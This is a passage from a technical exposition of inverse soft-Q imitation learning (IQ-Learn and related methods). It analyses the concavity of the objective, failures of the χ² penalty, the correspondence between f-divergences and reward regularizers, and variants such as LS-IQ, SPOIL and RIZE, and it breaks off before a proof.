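Maximising J*(Q) over Q is a single optimisation problem, but gradient ascent could still get stuck at a poor solution if J* is not concave. A function is concave if its value halfway between two points is always at least the average of its values at those points. Any point where the gradient of a concave function is zero is a global maximum.

J* is concave whenever φ is concave and nondecreasing. Garg and colleagues tabulate φ for six common divergences, and all but χ² meet this condition. χ² comes from the squared penalty φ(x) = x − x²/(4α). This exception matters because their Atari and simulated-robot results use χ².

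### Why a non-decreasing φ is enough

The soft value V*(s) is the maximum of Σ_a p_a·Q(s,a) − Σ_a p_a·log p_a over all action probabilities p. For each fixed p, this expression is linear in Q plus a constant, so its maximum over p is convex in Q. The reward T*Q = Q − γ·E[V*(s')] is a linear function of Q minus a convex one, so it is concave in Q.

Let Q_mid be the Q-function halfway between Q1 and Q2. Then for every state and action

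φ(T*Q_mid) ≥ φ(½·T*Q1 + ½·T*Q2) ≥ ½·φ(T*Q1) + ½·φ(T*Q2)

The first inequality holds because T*Q_mid is at least the average of the two rewards and φ never decreases. The second holds because φ is concave. Averaging over expert data preserves concavity, and the other term of J*, −(1−γ)·E[V*(s0)], is also concave.

The second derivative shows where each condition enters. Move Q along a straight line, Q + t·D, and let Var(s) be the variance of D(s,a) over actions when the softmax of Q chooses them. Var(s) is also the second derivative of V*(s), which gives

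d²J*/dt² = E_expert[φ''(r)·(dr/dt)² − γ·φ'(r)·Var(s')] − (1−γ)·E[Var(s0)]

Since φ'' and the last term can't be positive, J* can curve upward only if φ' is negative somewhere on the expert's data.

Concavity alone doesn't make the maximum unique, although Garg and colleagues present uniqueness as a consequence. For example, with no penalty, potential shaping changes Q but leaves J* unchanged. The maximum, if one exists, is unique when φ is also strictly concave and the expert takes every action in every state with positive probability. The curvature along a line between two Q-functions is then zero only if the reward for every state and action stays constant along it. Since each reward function has only one Q-function, Q must stay constant too.

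### What goes wrong with the squared penalty

With α = 1, φ(x) = x − x²/4 rises until x = 2 and then falls. In this example, a single state always leads back to itself, γ = 0.9, and the expert always takes the first of two actions. At Q = (30, 0) the soft value is almost exactly 30, so the reward of the first action is 30 − 0.9 × 30 = 3. For several policies, the table gives J(π, Q), the objective before the softmax replaces the policy.

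| Policy | V^π | Reward of first action | J(π, Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of Q | 30.00 | 3.00 | −2.25 |
| Coin toss | 15.69 | 15.88 | −48.7 |
| Always second action | 0 | 30 | −195 |

The softmax is supposed to minimise J, but here it gives the highest J of any policy. A worse policy lowers V^π, which raises the implied reward. The penalty on that reward grows with its square, so J falls.

J* also stops being concave. It equals −2.356 at Q = (31, 29) and −4.356 at Q = (49, 51). A concave function would be at least the average of these values, −3.356, at the midpoint (40, 40), but J* is −3.543 there. The line between the two points has direction (1, 1.222). Along this line, the first action's reward has zero derivative at the midpoint, so the φ'' term vanishes there. At the midpoint, φ' is −0.688 and the variance is 0.0123, and the second derivative along the line is 0.0076 − 0.0012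 = +0.0064.

J* is still the right function to maximise, because the shorter derivation in the previous section doesn't need φ to be non-decreasing.

### Where the optimum lies

Garg and colleagues fix the argument by showing that the solution never lies where φ is decreasing. For a fixed policy, the best reward satisfies φ'(r) = ρ_π/ρ_E. This ratio can't be negative, so r is at most 2α on the expert's data. They define the feasibility region as the set of pairs (π, Q) whose rewards satisfy this bound. It contains the best Q for every policy, as well as the saddle point. Within the region, the softmax still minimises J.

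For a fixed policy, the region is convex because T^π is affine. When the policy is the softmax of Q, the condition becomes T*Q ≤ 2α, and the set of Q-functions that satisfy it need not be convex. In the one-state example, (19, 17) and (37, 39) both give the first action a reward of 1.79, but their midpoint, (28, 28), gives 2.18, which exceeds the bound. J* is locally concave at every point of the region, but the line segment between two points in the region can pass outside it.

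The existence of this region also doesn't guarantee that a search starting outside it will enter it. This matters most for the version with a separate policy network. Starting from the coin toss in the table, gradient descent on J moves the policy towards always choosing the second action, away from the softmax. Soft actor-critic steps move the policy towards the softmax even where this raises J, and Garg and colleagues argue that training with these steps converges to the saddle point.

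### Holding φ constant beyond its peak

Holding φ constant beyond its maximum restores concavity everywhere. The modified function equals x − x²/(4α) up to x = 2α, where it reaches α, and stays at α for larger x. It is concave and never decreases, so the proof above applies.

The change leaves the χ² divergence as it was. For a given policy, each state-action pair in the expert's data contributes ρ_E times

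max over x of [φ(x) − t·x], with t = ρ_π/ρ_E

No policy has a negative occupancy, so t is never negative, and raising x above 2α can't increase the bracket for either version of φ. The maximum is therefore the same for both, and for α = 1 it is (1 − t)². The two versions would differ only for negative t, where the capped version makes the maximum infinite.

Capping φ corresponds to restricting the divergence to non-negative ratios when taking its convex conjugate. *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* (2020) points out that the conjugate of an f-divergence depends on the chosen domain. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) defines the divergence only for positive ratios, so it lists the quadratic conjugate of χ² only on the side corresponding to rewards below the peak.

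Sikchi and colleagues use the capped form, a conjugate with a max(0, ·) inside it, when they optimise over state values, because there they have to enforce non-negative occupancies. They keep the ordinary conjugate in their version over Q, where the constraints for a given policy already determine its occupancy measure.

With the cap, the softmax at Q = (30, 0) gives J = −2.00 and the coin toss gives −0.57, so the softmax again gives the lower value. J* at (40, 40) becomes −3.07, which is above −3.11, the average of J* at the two ends of the line.

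The cap can slow gradient ascent. A pair whose reward exceeds 2α contributes no gradient through φ. If every pair in the expert's data exceeds 2α, the only gradient comes from the soft value of the starting states, and the first steps change Q only at those states. The original quadratic lowers all of these rewards at once.

### Concavity in the reward

Even without the cap, J* has no false maxima when Q is a table with a free entry for every state and action. The previous section showed this through the saddle point, and it also follows from concavity in the reward. Write

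G(r) = E_expert[φ(r)] − max over π of (E_π[r] + H(π))

The first term is concave in r for any concave φ, even one that decreases in places. The second term subtracts a maximum of affine functions of r, which is convex, so it is concave too. Since J*(Q) = G(T*Q), the upward curvature of J* at (40, 40) comes entirely from the change of variables from r to Q.

A small change dQ in the Q-function changes the reward by (I − γP)·dQ, where P averages over the next state and the next action of the softmax policy. By the chain rule, the gradients are related by

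∇J*(Q) = (I − γP)ᵀ·∇G(r)

This matrix is invertible by the same Neumann series that inverts T^π. So if the gradient of J* is zero, the gradient of G is also zero, and r is a global maximizer of G. Every Q-function corresponds to some reward, so no other Q gives a higher J*.

*Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (2024) studies the general form of this situation for minimisation. A function has hidden convexity if it is a convex function of an invertible change of variables that doesn't squeeze distinct points too close together. The paper uses the same chain-rule step to prove that stationary points of such functions are global minima.

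For T*, the earlier error bounds limit the squeezing to a factor of 1 − γ, which affects how much a small gradient tells us. Combining the chain rule with the concavity of G gives

G(r_best) − G(r) ≤ (sum of |∂J*/∂Q|) · (largest gap between r_best and r) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the right side has a factor of 100, so J* can be well below its maximum even where it is nearly flat.

At (40, 40) the gradient is (−0.43, 0.26), so ascent moves away from the point with the wrong curvature. However, this example has no maximum for it to reach. J* equals the log-probability of the first action minus r²/4, so J* is always below zero, but it approaches zero if the first Q-value is 0 and the second falls without limit. The expert never takes the second action, so a penalty that averages over expert data does not constrain that action's reward.

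### Limits on the reward

Some penalties are hard limits, such as |r| ≤ R. In terms of the reward this is a convex set, but in terms of Q it usually isn't. The lower limit, T*Q ≥ −R, causes no difficulty because T*Q is concave. The upper limit does. In the one-state example with R = 3:

| Q | Reward of first action | Reward of second action |
|---|---|---|
| (36, 36) | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| (30, 26) | 2.98 | −1.02 |
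| Midpoint (33, 31) | 3.19 | 1.19 |

Both endpoints satisfy the limit but their midpoint violates it, so the limit does not define a convex set. Squashing the Q-network's output into a fixed range gives a convex set, but it barely limits the reward, as the earlier example showed.

*Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (2025) extends hidden convexity to constrained problems in which one invertible map makes both the objective and the constraints convex. T* is such a map here. In the first-order conditions for a constrained maximum over Q, the gradients of J* and of every limit on r contain the same matrix (I − γP)ᵀ, and removing it leaves the first-order conditions for the problem in r. That problem is concave with convex constraints, so any Q that satisfies the conditions is a global maximum.

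### A penalty that pulls towards a reference reward

*SPRINQL* adds a penalty λ·(r − r̄)², averaged over a weighted mixture of the datasets, where r = T^πQ and r̄ is a reference reward first trained to rank better demonstrations above worse ones. Because of this penalty, the softmax does not solve the inner minimisation, and the objective is non-convex in π.

The reference reward doesn't cause these two failures. Setting r̄ = 0 and λ = 1/4 gives the squared penalty from the one-state example, where both occur at Q = (30, 0).

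*SPRINQL* responds by maximising a lower bound. Write v for the discounted soft value of the next state, so that r − r̄ = Q − r̄ − v. Multiplying out the square gives a cross term 2(r̄ − Q)·v, and the method replaces r̄ − Q in it by max(r̄ − Q, 0). If Q is never negative, v isn't either, so the new penalty is at least as large as the old one. It can be rearranged as

[max(r̄ − Q, 0) + v]² + [max(Q − r̄, 0)]²

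Both brackets are non-negative and convex in Q, so their squares are convex and the new objective is concave for Q ≥ 0. The penalty also grows with v, so the softmax minimises the objective again.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose there is only one action, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, and γ = 0.99. Then Q = 100 and v = 99. If the reference reward is also 1, the exact penalty is zero, but the replacement is 99² + 99² = 19,602. Whenever the learned reward matches the reference, the replacement exceeds the exact penalty by 2v², so the two are equal only if v = 0. For long tasks, the new penalty mostly pushes Q and V towards small values.

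The exact penalty doesn't require this compromise. For each state and action, r − λ·(r − r̄)² peaks at r̄ + 1/(2λ). If we hold this expression constant for larger r, the objective becomes concave and keeps the same solution, for the same reason as before. In the tabular case, every local maximum is global even without this change, provided the penalty applies to T*Q.

*SPRINQL* nevertheless averaged 67.7 across three simulated-robot and three arm-manipulation tasks, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. The best competing method averaged 15.4. The ablations remove the reward penalty, the distribution matching or an extra term that keeps Q low. None compares the lower bound with the exact penalty, so they don't show whether the bound contributed to this result.

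### The objection to maximising over Q

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, question the order of the two optimisations. They start from an exact formula for how much average reward a policy π loses compared with the expert:

E_expert[r] − E_π[r] = E_expert[Q^π(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s)·Q^π(s,b)]

Here Q^π is the ordinary value function of π, without entropy. It depends on the unknown reward, but if some class of functions is sure to contain it, the loss is at most

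max over Q in the class: L(π, Q) = E_expert[Q(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s)·Q(s,b)]

A policy that makes this maximum small is therefore provably good. The telescoping identity shows that L is also IQ-Learn's J(π, Q) without entropy or a penalty. But IQ-Learn minimises over π first and then searches over Q. Moulin and colleagues object that the resulting function of Q can be highly non-smooth, and they see no clear way to infer the policy's performance from that function's value.

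Without entropy, the minimum over π is E_expert[Q(s,a) − max_b Q(s,b)], which has a kink wherever the best action changes. It is never above zero, so Q = 0 everywhere is a global maximum, even though every policy is equally good under that Q.

The entropy bonus removes the kinks, and Q = 0 then scores −log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. If the bonus has weight w, the second derivative of the soft value is Var(s)/w, so the function gets closer to having kinks as w shrinks. Garg and colleagues used weights of around 0.01 on small control tasks and 0.0001 on Atari. Where two actions tie, these weights make the curvature 100 to 10,000 times as large as at weight 1.

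Some guarantee on the policy is also possible. With no penalty and weight 1, J* is the average log-probability of the expert's actions. If it falls short of its value at the expert's own policy by ε, then ε is the average KL divergence from the expert's policy to the softmax of Q on the expert's states. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the KL divergence, turns this into a bound on the lost average reward for rewards between 0 and 1:

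E_expert[r] − E_π[r] ≤ √(ε/2) / (1−γ)

This bound is weak for long tasks. At γ = 0.99, even ε = 0.0002 gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative. The bound also requires the class to contain a Q-function whose softmax is close to the expert's policy. Moulin and colleagues want to avoid this kind of assumption, arguing that human behaviour may be too irregular to fit any simple class of policies.

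### SPOIL's guarantees

An alternative, SPOIL, keeps the policy as the outer variable. It starts with uniform action probabilities and repeats two steps K times. First, the critic finds the Q_k that maximises L for the current policy on the expert's data. Then the algorithm updates the policy by multiplying the probability of each action by exp(η·Q_k(s,a)), where η is the step size, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. After the last iteration, it returns one of its K policies at random.

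The expected loss of that policy is at most the average of L(π_k, Q_k) plus twice the average error from estimating L with finite data. A standard result on multiplicative updates bounds the first part by

log |A| / (η·K) + η / (2(1−γ)²)

With the best η, this is at most ε after K = 2·log |A| / ((1−γ)²·ε²) rounds. For four actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2.8 million rounds.

The second part determines how many demonstrations the method needs. If the value function of every policy is a linear combination of d known features, the number of expert samples needed grows like d/((1−γ)²·ε²), up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error ε takes about four times as many samples. The critic's step also has a closed form in this case.

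For a general class of Q-functions, the number of samples needed grows like 1/((1−γ)⁴·ε⁴) times a measure of the class's size, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many samples. The bound is worse because each policy is the softmax of a sum of up to K Q-functions, and a smaller ε requires a larger K. Neither bound depends on how complicated the expert's policy is.

Optimising over Q can still be difficult in SPOIL. L is linear in Q, but the critic's problem may not be concave if the class of functions isn't convex. The theorem assumes that the critic solves this problem exactly. In their neural-network version, Moulin and colleagues take one gradient step instead, and they think an equivalent guarantee is unlikely for such steps.

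### From tables to networks

A table of Q-values is feasible only for small problems. The closest alternative is a linear model, Q(s,a) = Σ_i θ_i·f_i(s,a), with known features f_i. If J* is concave in Q, it is also concave in θ, because Q is linear in θ.

The argument about stationary points fails for linear Q-functions. A zero gradient in θ only means that the gradient in Q is orthogonal to the features, so J* could still increase in a direction that the features can't represent. The rewards of linear Q-functions also don't usually form a convex set, so the concavity of G no longer rules out false maxima. With the squared penalty, capping φ is therefore more useful for a linear model than for a table.

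When a neural network represents Q, J* is concave in the network's outputs but generally not in the weights being trained, even without a penalty. In the one-state example, let the two Q-values be u·v and 0, where u and v are weights, as in a network with one linear hidden unit. J* is −0.313 at both u = v = 1 and u = v = −1, but −0.693 at their midpoint, u = v = 0. The midpoint also has zero gradient, although it is not a maximum.

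*Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) proves an intermediate result for teams of agents. Each agent i has its own Q-function, soft value V_i and implied reward r_i. One mixing network combines the negative rewards −r_i into a single number, and another does the same for the soft values. The method minimises a loss equal to the sum of the combined negative reward over the expert data, plus 1−γ times the average combined soft value at the start.

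Both −r_i and V_i are convex in the agents' Q-values. Applying a convex function that never decreases in any input preserves this convexity, by the same composition rule as for φ. The loss is therefore convex in the Q-values if both mixing networks are functions of this kind. Networks are if their weights are non-negative and their activations are convex and non-decreasing, such as ReLU. The implementation keeps the weights non-negative by taking their absolute values.

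The simplest mixing network is a weighted sum, which splits the problem into a separate one for each agent and leaves out how the agents depend on each other. In a StarCraft task with five units on each side, agents trained with the nonlinear mixing network won 63% of games, compared with 37% for a plain sum and 87% for the expert.

These conditions don't carry over to every method that learns values. *MisoDICE* (2025), which learns state values for a team from demonstrations of mixed quality, proves that a mixing network with several layers makes its objective non-convex, even if the activations are convex. A single linear layer preserves convexity. This is probably because objectives of this type contain the difference between the value of a state and the discounted value of the next one, so the combined value appears with both signs. A difference of two convex functions is generally not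 convex.

The loss that Bui and colleagues use in training also falls outside their theorem. To keep training stable, they apply x + x²/2 to the combined negative reward. The theorem requires a non-decreasing function, but this one decreases until x = −1. The squared penalty in the single-agent case has the same problem. Holding the function at −1/2 for all x below −1 would make the loss convex in the Q-values again.

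## Which reward regularizers give which statistical divergences?

The choice of φ affects more than whether J* is concave. With the max and the min swapped, the learner solves

min over π: d(ρ_π, ρ_E) − H(π), where d(ρ_π, ρ_E) = max over r: E_expert[φ(r)] − E_π[r]

Each φ therefore produces its own measure of distance between the learner's occupancy and the expert's. It is usually easier to choose the distance first and then find the φ that produces it.

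### From an f-divergence to φ

An f-divergence compares two distributions through their ratio. It takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the expert's data:

D_f = E_expert[f(t)], with t = ρ_π(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a)

A convex function is the highest of its tangent lines, so f(t) is the maximum over slopes u of u·t − f*(u), where f* is the convex conjugate of f. The best slope is u = f'(t). If we choose a slope u(s,a) for every state-action pair, the ratio turns an average over the expert's data into one over the learner's, because E_expert[u·t] = E_π[u]. This gives the variational form of the divergence:

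D_f = max over u: E_π[u] − E_expert[f*(u)]

Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, use this formula to train image generators, with one neural network producing images and another computing u. In imitation learning, u is the negative of the reward. Substituting u = −r gives

D_f = max over r: E_expert[−f*(−r)] − E_π[r]

which is the distance d with φ(x) = −f*(−x). The best slope becomes the best reward, r = −f'(ρ_π/ρ_E). Since f' increases with the ratio, pairs that the learner visits too often get low rewards.

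The χ² divergence has f(t) = (t − 1)². The expression u·t − (t − 1)² peaks at t = 1 + u/2, so f*(u) = u + u²/4 and φ(x) = x − x²/4. Multiplying f by α replaces φ(x) with α·φ(x/α), which gives x − x²/(4α), the form used in the earlier sections.

Garg and colleagues do this calculation for the common divergences. The allowed rewards in the table are those at which f*(−x) is finite.

| Divergence | f(t) | φ(x) | Allowed rewards | Best reward |
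|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | 1 + log x | above 0 | ρ_E/ρ_π |
| Reverse KL | t·log t | −exp(−x − 1) | any | −1 − log(ρ_π/ρ_E) |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | x/(1 + x) | above −1 | √(ρ_E/ρ_π) − 1 |
| χ² | (t − 1)² | x − x²/4 | any (the best is at most 2) | 2(1 − ρ_π/ρ_E) |
| Jensen-Shannon | t·log t − (t + 1)·log((t + 1)/2) | log(2 − exp(−x)) | above −log 2 | log ½(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π) |

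Forward KL averages log(ρ_E/ρ_π) over the expert's data, and reverse KL averages log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over the learner's. *f-GAN* puts the data distribution first, so it gives each name to the other function. GAIL uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With an optimal discriminator, its reward −log D equals log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), which is the reward in the last row plus log 2.

The lower limits on the reward are hard to enforce in practice. Nowozin and colleagues enforce such limits through the last layer of the network that computes u, for example by outputting −exp(−v) where u must be negative. IQ-Learn's network outputs Q, and IQ-Learn computes the reward by subtracting a second output of the same network from Q, so no choice of last layer can keep the reward above its limit.

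The limits matter from the first training step. With four actions and γ = 0.99, if Q starts at zero, every reward is −0.99 × log 4 = −1.37, where φ is undefined for forward KL, Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon. An entropy weight of 0.01, which Garg and colleagues used on small control tasks, shrinks the starting reward to −0.014. φ is then defined for Hellinger and Jensen-Shannon, but still not for forward KL.

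### Restricting the reward instead

An integral probability metric is the largest gap between two expectations over a chosen class of functions. To get one, leave φ as the identity and restrict the rewards:

d = max over r in the class: E_expert[r] − E_π[r]

If the class contains every reward between −R and R, the best reward is R where the expert goes more often than the learner and −R where the expert goes less often. The distance is then R·Σ|ρ_E − ρ_π|, which is 2R times the total variation distance (half the sum of absolute differences).

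If the class instead contains every reward that changes by at most K per unit of distance (the K-Lipschitz functions), the result is K times the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the expert always applies a torque of 0.50 in some state, and the learner always applies 0.51. The Wasserstein-1 distance between their actions is 0.01, while the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the actions never coincide.

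For total variation, Garg and colleagues apply a tanh to the Q-network's output to keep it within a fixed range. Bounding Q is necessary to keep the rewards within their limit, but not sufficient, as shown in an earlier section.

With φ as the identity, J* is the average log-probability that the softmax of Q gives to the expert's actions. For R = ½, four actions and γ = 0.99, the tanh lets two Q-values in a state differ by 377, so the softmax can still make one action e^377 times as likely as another. The bound therefore hardly constrains the policy, and with exact expectations the method amounts to ordinary supervised imitation of the expert's actions. This may partly explain why Garg and colleagues found total variation less effective than Wasserstein-1 or χ².

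A better implementation would restrict t to non-negative values, since ratios are never negative. The conjugate of R·|t − 1| then gives φ(x) = min(x, R). The upper limit on the reward becomes a cap on φ, and only the lower limit, r ≥ −R, remains as a constraint. As the previous section showed, this constraint keeps the set of allowed Q-functions convex.

For Wasserstein-1, Garg and colleagues use a gradient penalty, an extra loss on the slope of the network, and mention spectral normalization, which rescales the weights of each layer, as an alternative. Limiting the slope of Q again isn't the same as limiting the slope of the reward, but the mismatch can be much smaller. Suppose Q has slope at most K, and moving the current state and action by one unit moves the next state by at most L. Log-sum-exp doesn't increase the slope, so the reward has slope at most K(1 + γL), with no factor of 1/(1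 − γ). This bound is useless where L is very large, for example when a small change in action decides whether a robot's foot hits the ground. Garg and colleagues found Wasserstein-1 harder to stabilise in complex environments, but note that combining it with χ² keeps the penalty convex and makes training more stable.

### Why the learner doesn't match the expert

Even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, the learned policy generally differs from the expert's, as it did in the two-state example. The gap is easiest to study in a problem with one state, where the occupancy measure is just the list of action probabilities. Suppose the expert takes the first of two actions 80% of the time. If the learner takes it with probability p, the χ² divergence is 6.25·(p − 0.8)², and setting the slope of α·χ² − H to zero gives

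12.5·α·(0.8 − p) = log(p/(1 − p))

The solution is p = 0.571 for α = 0.1, 0.723 for α = 1 and 0.789 for α = 10. At α = 1 the two rewards are 0.19 and −0.77. They differ by 0.96, but a softmax reproduces the expert only if they differ by log 4 = 1.39.

The entropy bonus causes the gap, because the divergence is flat at the expert's policy and the entropy isn't. Garg and colleagues instead attribute the gap to the regularization constraining the class of policies, but every policy is available here, and the χ² divergence alone is smallest at the expert. Dividing the objective by the entropy weight shows that the solution depends only on the ratio of α to that weight. With α = 1 and a weight of 0.01, p is 0.799, and the bias hardly matters.

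The other divergences have the same bias to different degrees. The middle column of the next table uses each f as listed above. The last column rescales each f so that its curvature at t = 1 is 1.

| Divergence | Curvature f''(1) | p, as listed | p, equal curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | 2 | 0.723 | 0.680 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½ | 0.607 | 0.661 |
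| Jensen-Shannon | ½ | 0.606 | 0.660 |

Most of the variation in the middle column comes from scale. Near the expert, every smooth f-divergence is approximately a multiple of χ², so tuning α matters more in this example than choosing the divergence.

The choice of f matters more when the learner cannot closely match the target distribution. For example, Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of Gaussians, which it can't match. The best fit had a mean of 1.01 under forward KL and 1.58 under reverse KL.

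Integral probability metrics behave differently because they have a kink, rather than zero slope, where the learner matches the expert. With rewards limited to ±R, the two actions' rewards can differ by up to 2R. At R = 0.5, the learner takes the first action 73.1% of the time. Once R reaches 0.693, the difference can be log 4, and the learner matches the expert exactly. In general, the learner matches the expert exactly whenever some allowed reward makes the expert's policy optimal.

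### Three forms of reverse KL

The same divergence can have several variational forms, and they don't all train equally well. ValueDICE uses the Donsker-Varadhan form of reverse KL:

max over r: −log E_expert[exp(−r)] − E_π[r]

(Garg and colleagues' version lacks the minus sign in front of the logarithm.) Having the logarithm outside the expectation is a weakness. A small batch gives an unbiased estimate of the average, but the log of that estimate is biased, and so is its gradient. With a batch of one sample, −log exp(−r) equals r, so the exponential and the penalty both disappear.

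The f-divergence form in the table, with f(t) = t·log t, has no such logarithm:

max over r: E_expert[−exp(−r − 1)] − E_π[r]

Garg and colleagues propose a third form, based on f(t) = t·log t − t + 1:

max over r: E_expert[1 − exp(−r)] − E_π[r]

Since both occupancies sum to 1, the extra −t + 1 averages to zero and does not change the divergence. The best reward changes from −1 − log(ρ_π/ρ_E) to log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which is zero when the learner matches the expert.

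Garg and colleagues compared the three forms on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, using one expert trajectory, no further interaction with the environment, and 10 random seeds. The corrected form and Donsker-Varadhan performed similarly, and the standard form did noticeably worse. They suspect a problem with the Q-functions that are optimal under the standard form, but don't identify it.

The constant −1 is a likely cause. At γ = 0.99, lowering every reward by 1 lowers every Q-value by 100, so a network whose outputs start near zero must change them a lot. The shift does no other harm in a task that never ends, but LunarLander episodes do end, and Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) point out in *LS-IQ* that IQ-Learn gives terminal states a value of zero. The discounted length of an episode then depends on the policy, so the occupancies no longer have a fixed sum. The function t·log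 t is smallest at t = 1/e, which favours a learner that makes only about 37% as many visits as the expert, while the corrected f is smallest at t = 1, where the learner visits as often as the expert.

In another comparison with the same setup, Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and χ² performed similarly, while KL was worse. If the KL divergence used there was the standard reverse form, the constant may explain its result too, so the comparison is weak evidence about reverse KL itself. Both comparisons also cover only one task.

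### Where the expert never goes

As the previous section's one-state example showed, a penalty averaged over expert data doesn't limit the reward of a state-action pair missing from that data. If the learner visits such a pair, the objective grows without bound as the pair's reward falls, so the distance is infinite.

The χ² divergence is infinite if ρ_E = 0 anywhere that ρ_π > 0, because (ρ_π − ρ_E)²/ρ_E then divides by zero. When the expert is deterministic, this happens for every softmax policy, so J* has no maximum.

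The lower limits in the table would prevent this for some divergences. If the reward can't fall below −1, as for Hellinger, a pair that only the learner visits adds at most ρ_π to the distance. For Jensen-Shannon it adds log 2 times ρ_π, and for forward KL it adds nothing. But these limits would have to hold for every pair, and a penalty averaged over expert data only applies to the pairs in that data.

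With continuous actions, nearly every action the learner tries is missing from the demonstrations. Al-Hafez and colleagues report that penalising rewards only on the expert's data causes instability in this setting. Garg and colleagues had already found this in practice, so they also penalised rewards on the learner's data to make the Q-values more stable. But their theory covers only the penalty on the expert's data.

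### Penalising the learner's rewards as well

Al-Hafez and colleagues worked out what the modified penalty does. With equal weight on both sources, it is

ψ(r) = (c/2)·(E_expert[r²] + E_π[r²])

For each state-action pair, the reward then appears in

(ρ_E − ρ_π)·r − (c/2)·(ρ_E + ρ_π)·r²

This is a downward parabola, and its peak gives the best reward:

r = (ρ_E − ρ_π) / (c·(ρ_E + ρ_π))

The numerator is never larger in size than the sum in the denominator, so the reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c. It equals 1/c where only the expert goes and −1/c where only the learner goes. Substituting it back and adding up the pairs gives the distance

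(1/2c)·Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)² / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

Let m = (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2 be the even mixture of the two occupancies. Since ρ_E − m is half of ρ_E − ρ_π, the distance equals the χ² divergence χ²(ρ_E‖m) divided by c. It is at most 1/c because the mixture is positive wherever either distribution is.

Completing the square shows what the reward player does for a fixed policy. It minimises

½·E_expert[(r − 1/c)²] + ½·E_π[(r + 1/c)²]

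With r = Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(s')], these are squared errors in a Bellman equation whose reward is 1/c on expert data and −1/c on the learner's data. Soft Q Imitation Learning (SQIL), a simpler method, uses fixed rewards of 1 and 0, which are the targets for c = 2 with ½ added to both. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing important, although Al-Hafez and colleagues call a lower target of 0 infeasible in their setting.

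### What happens to the softmax

The new penalty depends on the policy, because half of it is an average over the learner's data. For a fixed reward, the terms that contain π are

−E_π[r] − (c/2)·E_π[r²] − H(π)

Minimising the terms that depend on π means maximising E_π[r + (c/2)·r²] + H(π). The best policy is therefore optimal for the reward r + (c/2)·r², not for r. IQ-Learn nevertheless uses the softmax of Q, the Q-function for r, which is the wrong policy.

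LS-IQ corrects this with a second network, the "regularization critic", which estimates the discounted sum of future r². Adding the future entropy and c/2 times this sum to an ordinary Q-function gives the current policy's soft Q-function for the reward r + (c/2)·r². The new policy is the softmax of this soft Q-function. Al-Hafez and colleagues describe it as the exact solution of the inner problem, which is true only once the policy has stopped changing. Before then, the softmax is one step of improvement towards the solution, because the critic evaluates the current policy and not the best one.

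The correction is small in the one-state example. With c = 1, the correct policy takes the first action 60.4% of the time. Using the softmax of Q instead gives 61.2%, which happens to be slightly closer to the expert's 80%. The reward shrinks as the learner approaches the expert, and its square shrinks faster. A small correction is consistent with the ablations by Al-Hafez and colleagues, who compared LS-IQ with and without the extra critics over ten seeds and found little difference.

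It is also possible to get the same distance without a penalty that depends on π. As a function of the ratio t, the distance is an ordinary f-divergence with f(t) = (t − 1)²/(2c(t + 1)). Applying φ(x) = −f*(−x) gives

φ(x) = (2/c)·(√(1 + 2cx) − 1) − x

for rewards from −1/(2c) to 3/(2c), with φ constant above that. Its best reward is (4/(1 + t)² − 1)/(2c). This is exactly r + (c/2)·r² for LS-IQ's best r, so the softmax of Q is the right policy again. The difficulty is the lower limit of −1/(2c), which has to hold on pairs that only the learner visits. LS-IQ's penalty takes care of those pairs automatically, because it includes the learner's data.

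*RIZE* keeps the penalty on both sources but measures rewards from two moving targets, λ_E for the expert's data and λ_π for the learner's:

c·(E_expert[(r − λ_E)²] + E_π[(r − λ_π)²])

Each target follows the average reward on its own data. The paper's lemma that the reward converges to a weighted average of the targets holds for the penalty alone. With the rest of the objective included, the best reward is a weighted average of λ_E + 1/(2c) and λ_π − 1/(2c).

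The difference matters because the targets move. If the learner and the expert visit no pairs in common, the reward on expert data is always 1/(2c) above its target, so that target keeps rising, while the learner's target keeps falling. Fixed targets would keep the rewards bounded in this case. In RIZE's experiments with ten demonstrations on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, the policy came to resemble the expert and the rewards stabilised. On Ant with three demonstrations, moving both targets worked best. Moving only the expert's target worked better than moving only the learner's, but neither of these single-target versions consistently reached expert level, and both slowly got worse during training.

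### Rewards that depend only on the state

A video of an expert may show which states it passed through without revealing its actions. Garg and colleagues adapt J* to this case by taking states from the expert and actions from the learner:

J_k(Q) = E[φ((T*Q)(s,a))] − (1−γ)·E[V*(s0)], with s from the expert's states and a from π_k

Here π_k is a frozen copy of the learner's policy, so the gradient doesn't pass through it. Once the policy π has stopped changing and equals π_k, the best reward satisfies

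φ'(r(s,a)) = ρ_π(s)·π(a|s) / (ρ_E(s)·π(a|s)) = ρ_π(s)/ρ_E(s)

The action probabilities cancel. Every action in a state gets the same reward, and what remains is a divergence between two distributions over states.

For an idealised version of this method, Garg and colleagues prove that no round makes the policy worse. Each round maximises J_k completely, and the softmax of the result becomes π_(k+1). If φ is concave and non-decreasing, the quantity

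F(π) = D_f(ρ_π(s)‖ρ_E(s)) − H(π)

never increases from one round to the next. (The χ² penalty qualifies once φ is constant beyond its peak.) The proof has three steps:

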